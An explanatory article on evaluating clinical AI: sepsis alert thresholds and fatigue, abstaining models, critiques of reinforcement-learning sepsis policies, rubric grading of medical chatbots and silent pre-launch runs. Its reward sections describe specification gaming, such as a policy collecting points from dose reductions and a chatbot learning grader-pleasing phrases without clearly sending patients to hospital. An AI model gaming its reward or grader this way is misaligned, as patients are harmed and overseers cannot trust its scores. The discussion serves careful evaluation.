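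The evidence from hospitals comes mostly from what staff say. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians often named sepsis alerts as unhelpful and rarely found them accurate or informative. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that looked at alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed, and in some cases staff had deliberately disabled alarms.

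Clinicians may not complain about alerts even when the alerts work poorly. One clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them.

Dismissing an alert takes much less time than checking a patient. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* reported a median dismissal time of seven seconds. It also showed that alerts can work, since the share of sinusitis patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after the alert began. If each of the 3,832 false alarms in Tuttle's data had led to one ten-minute visit, staff at the three hospitals would have spent about 640 hours on them in 11 weeks, or more than eight hours a day.

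All these studies measured overrides, prescribing, time or opinions, and none counted patients harmed because staff ignored a true alert. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites a US Food and Drug Administration report of 566 alarm-related deaths. Those alarms came from bedside monitors, not prediction models, and the total doesn't show how many patients would have lived with fewer false alarms.

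### How a lower threshold can reach fewer patients

If staff respond to a smaller share of alerts as the number grows, a more sensitive setting can do worse. Take the ward of 1,000 patients, 30 of whom develop sepsis:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 75% |
| True alerts | 18 | 24 |
| False alarms | 97 | 243 |
| Share of alerts that staff check | 80% | 50% |
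| Septic patients reached | 14 | 12 |
| Patients checked in total | 92 | 134 |

At the lower threshold, staff check more patients but find fewer who have sepsis. They would have to check at least 60% of the alerts to find as many as they do at the higher threshold. The response rates are invented, and the example assumes that staff skip alerts at random. If they can tell from the chart which alerts are likely to be correct, they will miss fewer patients with sepsis.

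Even without alert fatigue, staff have time to see only so many patients. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) works out the best threshold when staff check only some flagged patients, also check some unflagged ones, and may run out of time. Too few alerts leave staff time unused, but with too many, low-risk patients can take visits that higher-risk patients needed.

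Their solution is to calculate how many patients the hospital must flag to fill the available time and how many it should flag to make the average check as valuable as possible, then use the larger number. In their example, there are 100 patients, and staff check 60% of those flagged and 10% of the rest. With time for 40 checks, the hospital should flag 60 patients, which leads to 36 checks of flagged patients and four of the others. With time for only ten, it should flag 30, the number that makes the average check most valuable.

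Chan and colleagues simulated a sepsis service using data from the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. In the simulation, a physician assistant watched 200 patients and had time to check 10 to 100 of them per shift. Fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients reached up to 40% fewer septic patients than the best threshold for the time available. When time was very short, the best threshold for the Epic model flagged about 8% of patients.

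The choice of model also depended on staffing. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, they reached up to 22.8% more septic patients using an alternative model with a slightly lower AUROC than Epic's (0.806 against 0.826). The alternative was better at ranking patients near the top of the list, and the assistant had time to see only those patients.

These results come from a simulation, with response rates estimated in consultation with one clinician. In the simulation, the assistant checks 60% of flagged patients regardless of the number of alerts, which leaves out alert fatigue. If the response rate fell as alerts increased, low thresholds would probably look worse.

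### Fewer, better-placed alerts

The easiest way to cut false alarms is to exclude patients whom an alert cannot help, such as those who have chosen comfort care or whose doctors are already treating them for sepsis. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where each admission generated an average of 48 alerts, 92% of them clinically insignificant. More selective criteria cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted them more readily. The account is second-hand and doesn't report what happened to patients.

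Raising the threshold is just as easy, but it makes the model miss more deteriorations. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026), the chosen threshold produced about three false alerts for every true one, half the ratio in Tuttle's per-stay figures, but the model caught only 26.6% of deteriorations. Staff notice every false alarm but get no message when the model misses a patient, so complaints will tend to push the threshold upwards. A hospital that raises it should count the missed cases as carefully as the alarms.

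A hospital can sort alerts into tiers instead of using a single cut-off. The system might page a nurse for the highest scores and only change a colour on a list for lower ones. This makes sense if higher-scoring alerts are more often right, as *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) found with its own system. But the lower tier helps only if somebody regularly looks at the list. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, the evidence for tiers comes from single hospitals, as does the evidence for software that learns which alerts staff dismiss and suppresses similar ones.

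Another problem with learned suppression is that an override doesn't reliably show that an alert was useless. If doctors routinely override alerts about patients with atypical signs of sepsis, the software will learn to hide those alerts.

Muting removes repeat alerts, which Ancker and colleagues consider a promising target, but the right interval is uncertain. *P-WIN deployment* describes a children's intensive care model that sends no further alerts for 12 hours after each one, while other hospitals use four to eight hours. A long interval can suppress an important alert, as it did in Tuttle's simulation. As a compromise, hospitals could let an alert through if the patient moves into a higher tier during the muted period.

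### Sending alerts to a dedicated team

Duke University's hospitals changed who receives the alerts. An earlier automated warning score did not reduce unexpected intensive care transfers or deaths, and it caused considerable alarm fatigue among ward nurses, according to the Duke Institute of Health Innovation (DIHI). Since May 2025, a new deterioration model at the main hospital has paged the charge nurse of a specialist response team instead.

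The model updates its prediction every 20 minutes for patients on step-down units, where care is between that of a general ward and intensive care. After a page about a patient, it sends no more about that patient for six hours. The nurses who receive the pages helped lengthen this pause from four hours and exclude patients on comfort care. At a second hospital, the nurse reads the chart, briefly examines the patient, and calls the rapid response team only if the patient is actively deteriorating. A third hospital is setting its own cut-offs for medium, high and critical risk, based partly on how many patients its nurses can see.

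DIHI reports 8.7 pages a day at the main hospital, although its total of 3,966 pages in under 11 months works out at about 12 a day. Either number is manageable for a team whose job is to respond. Routing alerts to a specialist reduces the harm of each false alarm, because the ward nurse can keep working unless the specialist finds a problem, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. The hospital also has to pay for that specialist day and night, and the specialist may miss a change that the ward nurse, who knows the patient better, would notice. Duke is still studying whether the system prevents deterioration.

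### Models that abstain

A model can also decline to give a score when it has little basis for one. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built a sepsis model called COMPOSER that does this in three steps:

1. A neural network condenses the patient's data into a short numerical summary, in a way meant to reduce the influence of missing tests and local habits.
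2. The program compares this summary with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If it doesn't resemble either group closely enough, the program labels the case "indeterminate" and raises no alarm.
3. Otherwise, a second network calculates the risk of sepsis.

The second step uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for measuring how unusual a new case is compared with known ones. It can detect patients unlike those in the training data, as well as records with errors or too many missing values.

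Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on data from a hospital system that had not contributed to its training. In intensive care, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network with the same number of inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is about 21 a day instead of 142. Yet COMPOSER's PPV was only slightly higher, at 24.3% compared with 23.0%. Sensitivity was fixed at 80% for both models, so such a large reduction in false alarms should have raised the PPV much more. The false alarm rate and the PPV were probably calculated using different ways of counting alarms.

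Across all the test data, COMPOSER gave an indeterminate result instead of a score for roughly 20% of predictions in patients without sepsis and 8% in patients with it. Few septic patients had no score at all in the relevant hours (a median of 1.1% across the test groups). But Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should respond to an indeterminate result. They suggest sorting these cases by cause, so that too much missing data, for example, might prompt a request for blood tests.

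Staff may also misread an abstention as reassurance. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. The clinicians did three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions, including wrong ones. For the other group, the model withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions on which the model was wrong or would have deferred.

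| | No AI | Predictions shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Having the AI abstain eliminated nearly all of the extra overtreatment caused by its wrong predictions, but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI, even though they had to confirm beforehand that an abstention was not evidence for or against the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took an abstention to mean there was no diagnosis, or paid more attention to the conditions for which they could see a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by two points among those who had, though the study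 was too small to compare these groups reliably.

This study comes closer to measuring harm than the override studies do, because it counts treatment errors, but the patients were hypothetical. Every clinician worked through the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste may explain part of the difference.

### A second look at uncertain cases

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of COMPOSER. When the risk score falls between 0.5 and 0.75, this version uses a language model to read the clinical notes instead of abstaining. The language model extracts signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and a separate program ranks the possible diagnoses. For scores in this range, the system raises an alarm only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the language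 model finds a suspicion of bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 always trigger an alarm.

On past emergency-department records, this raised the PPV from 22.6% to 52.9%, and sensitivity hardly changed (72.9% to 72.1%). In live use at two emergency departments in 2024, the PPV was 58.2% and the sensitivity 70.8%. These figures are unusually good, but 18.4% of the patients in the live test had sepsis. If the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it equally well on a ward where 3% had sepsis, its PPV would be roughly 16%. The original COMPOSER's PPV would be about 4%.

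Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time of the alarm. Shashikumar and colleagues take this as a sign that even these alarms could be useful. The finding could equally mean that doctors already suspected an infection and learned nothing from the alarm.

The second look could also suppress the alerts a hospital most needs. Suppose the woman on the surgical ward has a score of 0.6, but nothing in her notes suggests an infection. The language model may find no suspicion of infection, and the system would then not send an alert.

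## Checking systems trained on a reward or graded by a score

Unlike a sepsis alert, a program that recommends drug doses has no label to learn from, because hospital records contain the doses that doctors chose, and nobody knows which dose would have been best. Its developers instead define a *reward*, a number that rises when a patient does well, and an algorithm searches for the decisions that maximize it. Developers can train medical chatbots in a similar way, using scores from people or programs that grade the answers. Rewards and scores are proxies too, and a system can get high ones while patients come to harm.

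### The AI Clinician

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program to make a series of decisions. The program learns a *policy*, a rule that picks an action for every situation, and adjusts it to earn as much reward as possible over time. A chess program can learn from millions of its own games, but a program that treats sepsis can't experiment on patients, so it has to learn from records of what doctors did.

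The most influential attempt dates from 2018, when Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained an "AI Clinician" on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. It recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They set up the problem like this:

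1. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, including vital signs and blood tests. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients, called states.
2. They divided the doses of each drug into five levels, which gave 25 possible actions.
3. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned 100 points at the end of the record, and one who had died lost 100. Nothing in between earned or lost points.
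4. They counted how often each action moved patients from one state to another, ignoring moves seen fewer than five times. An algorithm then found the action in each state with the highest expected reward, counting each later step at 99% of the one before.

They tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive care units. The outcome was death in hospital because 90-day survival was not available. The policy's *value*, its expected reward, was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors had given them 17% of the time. Patients whose doses happened to match the recommendations had the lowest death rate.

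A value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, compared with the 16.4% who did. That would be an extraordinary result for adjusting two treatments, given that the paper describes 10 to 15 years of failed attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments. The reward is close to the safety goal, since both concern survival, but the estimate of how many patients would survive is in doubt.

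### Grading a policy that nobody followed

The estimate relied on *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. A patient's weight is the product, over all the steps of treatment, of

(chance that the new policy picks the recorded action) / (chance that doctors pick it).

Suppose the policy always picks one dose, and doctors pick the same dose half the time. Each match doubles a patient's weight, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. One patient in 16 still has a nonzero weight after four steps, but only one in 8,192 does after 13, so the result depends on a few patients, most of them with short stays.

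Three of the AI Clinician's developers had helped to document this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). The team trained similar policies on data from the same hospital. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight in the evaluation. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all test patients. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had any weight.

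The AI Clinician's developers relaxed the rule by assuming that the policy would pick some other action 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a mismatch still counts only about 1/2,400 as much as an equally common match.

The patients who still count towards an estimate can also be unusually healthy. By one estimate that Gottesman and colleagues tried, the best policy was never to give either drug. That estimate counted only patients who had received neither drug, and they were the least ill.

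The matching doses are also weak evidence for the AI Clinician. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between the actual dose and the dose their own policy recommended. Death rates were again lowest where the gap was zero, but the curves were similar for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to match the doses survivors received.

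Their learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which could kill them. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Because the data included almost no similar patients who went untreated, the algorithm rated withholding treatment above aggressive treatment, which had a record of bad outcomes. This is the same overlap problem as in the pneumonia data.

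Developers can use two of their other experiments as checks. In the first, they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, with 100 groups, and the new policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. A doctor would have little reason to follow advice that depends so heavily on the random starting point. In the second, they let the program decide only when to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it did so noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but the breathing tube was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

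### The critics and the reply

In February 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues, in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out a warning sign in the AI Clinician paper's own graph, where giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most of the 500 trial models. They argued that importance sampling was unfair to doctors because a patient's death despite good care counts against them, but barely affects the score of a policy that recommends a different treatment for that patient.

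Jeter and colleagues also built their own version with 5,366 patients. In one case, the patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period, and the program recommended no treatment. They attributed this partly to the reward. Fluids and vasopressors affect blood pressure quickly, but a reward based only on survival doesn't directly train the program to learn that connection.

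A month later, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the critics had tested a different model on an unrepresentative group, since all 5,366 patients had received both drugs. They called the single case cherry-picked and noted that the patient's doctors had also tolerated the low blood pressure for more than ten hours. They had never presented the AI Clinician as ready for use on patients.

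The developers have the better argument about the choice of reward. They cite trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but survival got worse. A program rewarded for good blood pressure might learn to choose treatments that improve it but make patients more likely to die.

The developers' defence of the evaluation is weaker. They agreed that the no-drug policy had scored well because only the healthiest patients counted towards its score. They denied that this had inflated their own policy's score, on the grounds that their policy recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. That difference doesn't show that their policy's score was based on enough typical patients. Counting the patients who contributed most to the score and describing how ill they were would test this directly. The developers also accept that importance sampling provides little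 information about cases where the program and the doctors disagree, which are the only cases where following the program would change a patient's treatment.

The researchers sensibly restricted the program to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, but in the other 237, 5% or fewer had.

### When small rewards add up

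A developer can reward survival and short-term signs together, but then has to decide how many points each is worth. The Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock (OVISS) study used reinforcement learning to decide when patients on one vasopressor, norepinephrine, should start a second, vasopressin. According to *ABC’S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to such studies, the reward included a loss of 20 points for a death and a gain of 1 point when the norepinephrine dose fell. The guide warns that these values had no empirical basis and that repeated small rewards can dominate.

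If these were the only terms, and later points counted as much as earlier ones, a policy would get 5 points for a patient whose dose fell 25 times before she died and 3 for a patient who survived after three reductions. Vasopressin itself raises blood pressure, which lets staff reduce the norepinephrine, so a policy could gain points by starting vasopressin early whether or not that saved anyone.

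CHEST Physician reports that starting vasopressin earlier, as the learned rule advised, was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital. This result is measured in deaths rather than reward points, so it gives some reassurance about the reward, but it comes from past records. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist, told the magazine that the study supports earlier vasopressin, which guidelines already favour, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

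### Four-hour steps and reversed causes

Another flaw arises before training, when developers divide the records into time steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier studies of sepsis treatment, 11 of which, including the AI Clinician study, used four-hour steps.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure averages 78 between 8 a.m. and noon. At 1 p.m. it falls to 52, and a nurse starts a vasopressor ten minutes later. The next two readings are 74 and 78, so the average from noon to 4 p.m. is 68, above the usual minimum of 65.

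If the developer pairs each average with the treatment given in the same four hours, the data show a patient with acceptable blood pressure getting a vasopressor. The average hides the low blood pressure that prompted the treatment, and it includes the drug's effect, which in live use can't be measured before the dose is chosen. A policy trained on such data may recommend vasopressors for patients who don't need them, a danger Jeter and colleagues had also described.

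Sun and Tang of Emory University pair each state with the treatment in the *following* window, so that the drug can't affect the measurements meant to precede it. But in this example, that would pair the afternoon's vasopressor with the morning average of 78. The lower afternoon average would come next, as though the drug had caused the fall.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens in real intensive care patients on insulin. They looked at pairs made up of a blood sugar reading and the insulin dose change that followed it. Even with the recommended shift, cutting the records into time steps reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in more than 70% of these pairs.

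Frost and colleagues then trained three kinds of program on data from 30 simulated patients with diabetes and let each one treat the patients. With four-hour steps, all three did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than programs trained on the original timings. Evaluating the programs in the usual way, on the same processed data, gave estimates 1.5 to 3 times better than their real performance. The experiment simulated insulin treatment rather than sepsis treatment, and its clinician acted at random intervals, not in response to a crisis as a doctor would. But the researchers could compare the estimates with the programs' real performance, which isn't possible in studies of old hospital records.

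Shorter time steps may help. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and the best and most consistent policies used steps of one or two hours. They too tested their policies only on past data, as is normal in the field. Of 50 medical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 did the same, and three tested their policies in trials with people.

### Answers that graders like

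Language models that advise patients or clinicians raise a similar problem. After a model has learned to produce text, its developer usually trains it further to give answers that score well. In *preference training*, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. With a *rubric*, experts list what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth, and another language model often marks the answers. Developers also use rubric scores to choose between finished models.

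Both methods reward what a grader can recognise in the text. Someone comparing two answers about vomiting may prefer the kinder and better organised one and not notice that neither mentions a reason to go to hospital. Because both answers omit this, the comparison does not train the model to include it.

A rubric can name the missing advice and still give it too little weight. Suppose a 24-year-old man with type 1 diabetes writes that he has been vomiting since last night, is very thirsty and is breathing fast, and asks what he should eat. Together with the vomiting, fast breathing suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs emergency treatment. Here is how an invented rubric might mark two answers:

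| Item | Points available | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to go to an emergency department now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tells him not to stop his insulin | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Explains how to keep fluids down | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Suggests checking his blood sugar | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Explains possible causes in plain words | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Asks about other symptoms | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Is kind and well organised | 4 | 4 | 4 |
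| Total | 40 | 30 (75%) | 20 (50%) |

The long answer treats the fast breathing as part of a stomach bug but still scores much higher than the short one, even though the emergency advice is worth more points than any other item. If the hospital item is *must-pass*, so that an answer without it scores zero, the long answer falls to 0% and the short one stays at 50%.

A must-pass item has less effect on an average over many questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions describe emergencies, and a model misses every one but is otherwise perfect. If each missed emergency still earns 75%, the model's overall score is 98.75%. If must-pass items reduce each of those scores to zero, the overall score is 95%, which still looks excellent, so a developer has to report the emergencies separately.

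The wording of the item matters too. An answer would pass "Mentions ketoacidosis" even if it told the man to see his doctor in a day or two. A safer item would require the answer to send him to the emergency department immediately, and an answer that recommended going only if he gets worse would fail.

### Errors in both directions

ChatGPT Health, a consumer service OpenAI launched in January 2026, made this mistake in an independent test. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 clinician-written scenarios covering 21 fields of medicine. They varied details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care to make 16 versions of each scenario, and collected 960 responses. Three doctors had set the correct urgency for each case using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to TechBriefly's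 *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52% of true emergencies* (2026).

ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the service told patients with ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. According to Digital Health Insights (2026), in one case of early respiratory failure the service described the danger in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. A grader looking for medical knowledge could have given that answer a good mark.

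It also sent about 65% of the non-urgent cases to a doctor. (The study's abstract gives figures of 48% for emergencies and 35% for non-urgent cases. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) presents these as error rates, but they fit the other figures only as the shares it got right.)

The service was less accurate for emergencies and minor complaints than for cases in between, which suggests that its advice leaned towards seeing a doctor soon. Making it more cautious overall might catch more emergencies, but would send even more people with minor complaints to a clinic.

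ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, so a test with only those cases would have missed the problem. When a scenario played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect.

The test used written scenarios, and 16 versions of one scenario are not 16 independent cases. The percentages could change with a different set of 60 scenarios. The test also doesn't show that preference or rubric training caused the errors because, as a commentator told Medical Brief, outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained the service. The results describe the product within weeks of its launch and may not hold for later models. Developers can rerun the test, since Ramaswamy and colleagues provide a supplement with an inventory of the scenarios and the under-triage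 rate for each emergency.

### Weighing errors and checking the grader

After counting both kinds of error, evaluators still have to decide how much each one matters. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, 50 of them about emergencies, and both are right 90% of the time. The first misses 30 emergencies and sends 70 people to hospital needlessly, while the second misses 5 and sends 95. If clinicians judge a missed emergency to be as bad as 20 needless visits, the first model's errors are as bad as 670 needless visits and the second's are as bad as 195.

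Choosing the weights is a matter of judgement, as it is for alerts, and the developer should do it before seeing the results. Adding must-pass items only to the emergency questions would teach a model to send everyone to hospital. The non-urgent questions need their own must-pass item, which an answer fails if it recommends urgent care without a reason.

All of this depends on the grader marking correctly. If a language model does the marking, clinicians should mark a sample of the same answers without seeing its marks. Overall agreement can mislead when failures are rare, as accuracy did on the ward of 1,000. If clinicians fail 10 of 200 answers on the emergency item, a grader that passes every answer would still agree with them 95% of the time. The developer should therefore include many failed answers in the sample and report how many of them the grader caught and how many good answers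 it failed.

As in a chart review, two clinicians should mark each answer. If they can't agree on whether a scenario is an emergency, the scenario is a poor choice for a must-pass item. Training changes the model's answers, so clinicians need to check a new sample after each round. For example, a model that earns points for recommending hospital may learn phrases that satisfy the grader without clearly telling the patient to go.

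## Running the model silently before it goes live

A hospital can use old records to check a model's label, its dependence on doctors' orders and its alert threshold. But old records are tidier than the live records the model will use, because staff have since filled gaps and corrected mistakes. In *silent running*, the model scores patients while they are in hospital, and the hospital stores the scores where staff can't see them. Other names for this include silent trial and shadow evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence in context*, 2025). Practice varies, and according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, there is no formal guidance on how to do it.

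### Setting up the run

1. Freeze the model. Dutta and colleagues kept the version, training settings and calibration unchanged throughout their study. The hospital should also freeze the alert threshold and muting rule, or its results will describe a mixture of systems.

2. Fix the outcome and the pass marks. Before the run starts, write down the label, the time horizon and the results that would stop the launch. The children's intensive care study in *P-WIN deployment* used a threshold that had caught 80% of emergencies in old data. Over 90 silent days in 2026, the same threshold caught 73%. Had the researchers chosen a threshold afterwards, they could have picked one that still gave 80%.

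3. Store what the model saw. Each score needs a time, a version number and the input values behind it, because staff may later correct those values in the main database.

4. Keep the scores away from anyone treating the patients. The hospital also has to decide what a researcher should do on noticing an untreated patient in danger. Reading charts only after discharge avoids most such dilemmas.

5. Keep every patient in the count. Tuttle and colleagues excluded 119 stays because the first score came only at the onset of sepsis. The model could not have warned anybody about those patients. Counting them as missed cases would lower its sensitivity from 62% to about 56%.

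### How long to run

The length of the run depends on how many patients develop the condition. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise choosing how narrow the 95% confidence interval should be, then working out the sample size. If the expected sensitivity is s and the hospital wants to know it to within d on either side, the number of patients with the condition is about

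1.96² × s(1 − s) / d².

To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or 93, patients with sepsis. If 3% of stays involve sepsis, it needs 3,100 stays to include that many.

| Margin on a sensitivity of 60% | Patients with sepsis | Stays at 3% incidence |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 points either side | 30 | 1,000 |
| 10 points | 93 | 3,100 |
| 5 points | 369 | 12,300 |
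| 3 points | 1,025 | about 34,200 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many patients. A hospital with 1,000 eligible stays a month would need about three months for a margin of 10 points and about a year for a margin of 5 points. The P-WIN study had 99 emergencies, and its interval of 64% to 81% is about what the formula gives. But those emergencies occurred in only 62 patients, and repeated events in one patient usually provide less information than the same number of events in different patients.

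The 93 patients are enough only to estimate overall sensitivity. If a fifth of sepsis cases occur on surgical wards, the hospital needs 15,500 stays to estimate sensitivity there to within 10 percentage points. A run that collects its cases in three summer months will also give little information about the model's performance in winter, when wards are fuller and more patients have chest infections.

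A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues call this a starting point, because precision also depends on how the model's predictions are spread. To show the danger of small samples, they simulated a model whose probabilities were exactly right and tested it on repeated samples of 100 patients. Among patients given a risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across samples. They recommend calculating the sample size needed for each important performance measure and using the largest.

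The unfavourable end of the confidence interval should meet the pass mark. If a hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 50%, a result of 60% from 93 patients only just passes, because the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 50%.

### What live data reveal

Inputs often arrive later than old records suggest. A nurse may measure a patient's blood pressure at 2 p.m., type it in at 5 p.m. and enter the time as 2 p.m. The archive then shows a 2 p.m. reading that the model could not have used until 5 p.m.

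*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of such differences at the University of Michigan. The model predicted which inpatients would catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.778 on archived records from 2019–20. Over the next year, it silently scored 26,864 live stays, and its AUROC was 0.767. Its probabilities also became less accurate. One possible explanation was that the model had gone out of date, because the pandemic had changed both the patients and their care.

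To test this, the researchers waited until the archive had caught up, then extracted the same live patients from it and scored them again. Any difference between the two sets of scores must come from the data handling, because the patients are identical. They concluded that data handling accounted for most of the gap. The fall in AUROC was small, but this model made one prediction a day and could tolerate inputs up to eight hours old. The same delay would be far more damaging to a sepsis alert that gives two hours' warning.

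Some inputs are missing when the model needs them. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict which patients at three London hospital sites would need intensive care after planned surgery (*Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*). One used routine clinical data, and the other added information from booking and assessment forms. The forms were 85–95% complete in old records but only 45–55% complete in live ones, because staff filled many of them in later.

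| | Old records | Silent run, one day before surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Routine data: typical error in beds needed at the largest site | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Routine data plus forms: the same error | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Staff's own bed requests: the same error | 0.96 | 1.64 |

In the old records, the richer model beat the simpler one and the staff's requests beat both, but the order reversed in live use. The silent run lasted only three weeks and included 81 intensive care admissions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the missing forms are a clear reason for the change.

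A technical difference in the data can make a model no better than chance. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Toronto model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in silent running, where it flagged every kidney. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs brought the AUROC back to about 0.85. The new patients were also younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

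The team then retrained the model and ran it silently on a second group of patients, where it reached about 0.91. They needed a second group because they had used the first to find and fix the fault, so good results on the first would have proved little.

Performance often falls even without such a fault. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside hospital records, tested 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower in silent running, and the paper recommends using the silent figures to make the final decision to launch. Language models need the same check. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, a system that reads clinical notes did worse in a three-month silent run in 2025 than on old notes. It agreed with human reviewers on how severe the reactions were in 62% of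 884 notes.

Running a model silently also lets a hospital count alerts directly. P-WIN produced an average of 0.21 alerts per patient-day, which suggests about 20 a day in a full 100-bed unit, and 4% of them were correct. That average gives a two-day stay the same weight as a two-month stay, so a hospital planning its staffing should count alerts per shift, including the busiest shifts.

The hospital can compare the model with its existing methods on the same patients. P-WIN caught 73% of emergencies, against 39% for the unit's rule-based warning tool and 23% for the staff meetings held every 12 hours to identify high-risk patients. The meetings had a broader purpose than predicting these particular emergencies, and their warnings were right more often (10% of the time).

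A silent run cannot show how staff will respond to the alerts. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent run cannot directly establish whether a tool reduces workload. Nurses may ignore the alerts, or they may check flagged patients promptly but watch everyone else less closely. Their responses would also change the model's later scores, so the PPV from a silent run is only an estimate of the PPV after launch.

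### Reading the charts

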